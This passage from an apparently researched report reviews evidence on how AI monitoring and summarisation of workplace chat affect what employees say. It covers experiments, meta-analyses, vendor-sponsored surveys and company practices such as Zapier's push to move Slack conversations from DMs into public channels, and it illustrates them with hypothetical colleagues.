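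| Experiment | People | Measure | Watched by AI | Watched by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled being monitored in real life | 107 | Wish to resist, out of 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| Theme park task | 157 | Ideas per student | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| Theme park task, with closer controls | 117 | Ideas per student | 6.18 | 7.74 |
| Imagined call-centre job, calls used to evaluate staff | 422 | Intention to quit, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.92 |
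| Imagined call-centre job, calls used only for helpful feedback | 392 | Intention to quit, out of 7 | 4.34 | 4.55 |

The last two rows come from one experiment with 814 people, and neither difference in intention to quit was statistically significant. But when the purpose was evaluation, people expected significantly less autonomy under an algorithm.

The theme park results are the closest of these to speech at work, because the students had to put ideas into words. Those who thought an AI was watching produced 27% fewer ideas in one experiment and 20% fewer in the other. Since every student was monitored, the experiments can't show how many ideas they would have had if left alone. In the first experiment, 31% of the students with an AI monitor criticised the monitoring, against 7% of those with a human monitor, though none of them had a job to lose.

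The two sets of experiments may be consistent if people's reactions depend on who uses the results. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people fear software will misread them when it evaluates them, but like not being judged when it only gives them advice. Ruth might welcome a tool that privately warned her that a message sounded harsher than she meant. Microsoft's Communication Compliance and similar tools pass the messages they flag to a human reviewer, so the software can misread an employee and a person can also judge them.

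### Newer studies of AI, trust and speech

Cullen and colleagues studied a different reason to hold back. They showed 1,039 employed Americans one of two videos about what AI can do at work. Only one explained that employers can train such systems on data from monitoring their staff. Some participants had useful information about their work in personal email, unofficial chats or their own AI prompts. Those among them who had seen the explanation were 6.38% less willing to share this information with their employer. They were also more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individuals' work.

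This preliminary draft measured only what people said they would do, but it suggests that monitoring could lead even employees with no complaints to say less. Ruth might stop explaining in Slack how she handles a difficult client if she thought her employer would use the explanation to replace her.

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) measured the behaviour of workers on an online platform who did a categorisation task with AI recommendations. When an evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they used it less, and their performance fell. The workers had some reason to worry, since evaluators penalised three extra uses of the AI slightly more than one wrong answer. An employee who knows that her manager receives reports on her conversations with Claude might likewise use it less, or use a private account. But accepting a recommendation is very different from complaining about a manager,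 so the findings may not apply to what employees say in chat.

*Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) draws on three rounds of questions answered by 435 European crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online. It reports that algorithmic surveillance reduced trust and perceived fairness and increased concern about privacy. The effects were stronger when workers thought the system took their behaviour out of context, as a summary that misses Ruth's sarcasm would. Crowdworkers seldom have a regular team or manager, so the results may not apply to an office.

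No public study appears to have measured workplace chat before and after an employer introduced AI summaries. Long chat archives exist, such as the one Watanabe and Ishimaru used to estimate what employees knew. A good study would introduce summaries to some teams earlier than others, then compare how often people complained, disagreed or asked for help. It would also need to survey employees anonymously about their use of personal apps, because the Slack data would not include conversations they moved there.

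Tamme and Levin (2026), in *AI-Mediated Employee Voice and Performance*, propose a trial that would randomly assign about 2,000 consultants to a weekly conversation with an AI, a human coach with surveys, or no organised way to give feedback. They would then track performance for three to six months. They expect AI to be better at collecting suggestions but worse at making people feel heard. The trial has no results yet, and because the consultants would know they were giving feedback, it won't show what happens when software analyses messages they wrote to each other.

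### What employees tell surveys

Surveys show what people think of monitoring, or what they say they do about it, and many are sponsored by companies that sell related products. *A surprisingly high number of workers say they're okay with their employer* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports a survey by Qualtrics, whose software helps employers collect and analyse feedback. *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025* promotes the note-taking product of its publisher, Fellow. Reworked reports figures from ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software, and from the American Psychological Association, a professional body.

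| Who ran it | Finding | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Qualtrics | 43% of 1,000 office workers would probably or definitely share work messages and email to help fix problems; just under a third were against it | It asked about sharing voluntarily, for employees' benefit |
| Fellow | 84% of users change how they speak when an AI note-taker is present | They might only be speaking more clearly |
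| ExpressVPN | One in six employees have considered quitting over monitoring they found invasive | Few of them may actually have quit |
| American Psychological Association | More than half of monitored employees feel tense or stressed at work | Unmonitored employees may be stressed too |

In a 2023 survey, 56% of employees felt anxious about being watched and 43% called it a violation of trust, according to an article the AI Now Institute republished. The article doesn't name the survey's sponsor, which makes the figures hard to assess.

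Qualtrics' 43% figure is the best evidence that many employees would accept some analysis of their messages. But a DM has at least two participants, and if willingness were spread at random, both would agree in only about 18% of pairs (0.43 × 0.43). The real share could be higher because friends may think alike, but an employer that relied on volunteers would still have to exclude many conversations.

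Consultants describe something similar in meetings. In Korn Ferry's *Are You Recording This?*, Peter McDermott says people become guarded because they are thinking about who will read the transcript, which he calls the "what will the AI summary say" effect. *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026), published by ASAE, an association for association executives, mentions qualitative studies suggesting that recording can chill discussion. These reports make the effect plausible but don't show how common it is. A manager who wasn't in the meeting may not notice it because, as an article in Reworked notes, a transcript doesn't show what people softened or avoided.

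### What monitoring could do for employees

The best argument for scanning messages is that it could protect people who are afraid to report harassment. *Breaking the silence*, on mistreatment at work, explains that employees who don't feel safe speaking up tend to withhold their concerns. Software could find abuse they never reported, as Christopher To suggested.

Neither meta-analysis isolates harassment. Siegel and colleagues come closest by examining counterproductive behaviour, which includes humiliating coworkers as well as loafing and wasting resources. Across 11 samples, monitoring had a slight positive correlation (0.09) with this behaviour, whereas a deterrent effect should make the correlation negative. Some employees may misbehave because they resent being monitored, or employers with more misconduct may monitor more. Either way, the result does not support the idea that monitoring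 generally improves behaviour.

An archive can help a victim like Priya without continuous scanning, because human resources can search it once she complains about Martin. Scanning everyone's DMs might even make it harder for her to come forward. She might first want to ask Ruth privately whether Martin had treated Ruth the same way, but she would be less likely to ask if she thought human resources would read the question before she had decided what to do.

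Another argument for analysing messages is that it could reveal problems that surveys miss. Benjamin Granger, Qualtrics' chief workplace psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that surveys cover only the questions leaders think to ask, while "passive listening" can reveal burnout or disengagement they didn't know about. The consulting firm in Tamme and Levin's proposal shows why this appeals to employers. It surveys its teams every week, but the response rate in 2025 was 60%, and in a sample month only about 19% of surveys contained a written comment.

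Finding more problems helps only if someone fixes them. Tamme and Levin describe research on 555 concerns and suggestions that employees raised through a formal process over four years. The organisation acted on 71% of them on average, and on 83% of the urgent ones. Those employees had chosen to speak up and knew that someone was keeping track. No comparable evidence shows that leaders act more often on problems they find by analysing private chat. If Martin's director already knows about the shifting deadlines and has done nothing, a weekly summary of Ruth's frustration won't help her.

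### What might soften the effect

In Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), Granger distinguishes listening, which is disclosed and aggregated and leads to no punishment, from monitoring, which is often secret and has consequences for bad behaviour. His example of listening is a company that tells staff at a quarterly webinar that it will analyse the questions and chat for common themes. He advises employers to earn trust by acting on survey results before they analyse anything passively.

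The distinction is useful, but Qualtrics sells listening tools and benefits if employers see them as different from surveillance. Many systems also fall between Granger's two categories. For example, an employer could announce that it scans every DM and disciplines people for what it finds, which would be open but still harmful. Granger also says that combining behaviour, surveys and comments better predicts who will perform well or leave. Predictions about individuals are hard to reconcile with his promise to aggregate data.

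Reasonable evidence supports telling employees about monitoring. Ravid and colleagues found that employees had better attitudes to monitoring when it was more transparent and less invasive, but that monitoring was associated with stress whatever its characteristics. Notice may also increase self-censorship among employees who didn't know about the monitoring. A specific notice could reduce needless caution. If Ruth's employer told her that it summarised only public project channels, and she believed it, she could still write freely to Owen.

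Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to state the purpose of monitoring. In the draft by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring with no explicit purpose correlated at −0.27 with employees' attitudes, compared with −0.20 when the purpose was to manage performance and 0.05 when it was administration or safety. The −0.27 and 0.05 figures each come from only three samples. Stress barely varied with purpose. Siegel and colleagues found differences too small and uncertain to interpret. Schlund and Zitek's call-centre experiment gives clearer support. Participants expected more autonomy and were less inclined to quit when the purpose was to help them improve, but they were only imagining the job.

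Aggregation should reduce the fear of consequences, and Ravid and colleagues count group-level data as less invasive than data on individuals. But their finding about invasiveness covers several features together, so it doesn't show how much aggregation alone helps. In a small team, where Martin might work out who was unhappy, employees would have good reason to stay wary.

A ban on using the results for discipline probably matters more, because it directly addresses what employees fear. Ethical Systems cites an earlier review by Ravid's team in which monitoring harmed job satisfaction more when employers used it to punish. In the meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues, the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 when monitored employees had performance targets and −0.08 when they didn't, although the confidence intervals overlapped. None of these studies tested a written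 ban on disciplinary use. Employees would have to believe the ban, and they could stop believing it after one dismissal based on a DM.

There is least evidence about giving staff a say. *Beyond Positive Response Rates* reviews earlier work and concludes that acceptance of AI monitoring depends less on how well the technology works than on whether employees consider its governance legitimate and trustworthy. It supports involving employees in the design. Siegel's doctoral dissertation examined participation as one factor that might make monitoring feel less threatening. But employees can accept a system without speaking freely under it. If a German works council kept DMs out of the summaries, employees would have a more concrete reason to keep talking than if they were consulted and the system stayed the same.

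### Moving conversations out of DMs

Some companies encourage staff to post in public channels instead of messaging privately, so that AI agents can use what they write, according to UC Today's *Why Employers Want Your Slack DMs Where AI Can See Them*, which draws on a 2026 Wall Street Journal report. Wade Foster, chief executive of the software company Zapier, tracks how much of his leadership team's messaging is public. His own share is 79%, his chief marketing officer's is 98%, and he considers 80% realistic for most leaders. Zapier also records internal meetings and posts the notes in Slack.

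The companies that sell these tools recommend the same thing. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, about how Slack uses AI agents, advises firms to "default to public channels" because agents can't learn from decisions in DMs. There is a good case for this even without AI. If Martin tells Owen in a DM that the client has agreed to Monday, Priya may rush needlessly to finish by Friday because she can't see the message.

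But if Ruth moves a conversation from a DM to a public channel, Martin can ask Slackbot about it, and so can the chief executive, as Marc Benioff described doing at Salesforce. Mathijs De Vaan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who has talked to employees about the change, agrees that DMs contain important information. He warns that people may stop being candid in chat once they think AI can read it. In its published advice on working across cultures, Salesforce says some colleagues won't object in public even when they have serious concerns, and recommends following up with them individually.

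Targets for the share of messages sent publicly could add to the pressure, even if nobody reads the DMs. Zapier reportedly tracks this share for its leaders. If Martin set the same target for his team, Ruth might worry that a low share made her look secretive. The share is also a poor measure of openness. Someone who sent 79 public messages and 21 private ones could raise it from 79% to 98% by sending 1,029 public messages and just as many private ones as before.

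UC Today argues that these policies fall outside Britain's existing monitoring rules because employees choose where to post. This reading is too simple, since data protection law covers personal data in public channels as well as in direct messages. UC Today also notes that the UK government has been consulting on stronger safeguards for monitoring technology.

Foster's percentages show where his leaders post, but not what they have stopped saying. An employer could get much of the benefit by asking staff to make decisions in public channels while telling them plainly that complaints and personal matters can stay in DMs. The message "The client has agreed to Monday" would then be public, and Ruth could still tell Owen in a DM that she was done covering for Martin.
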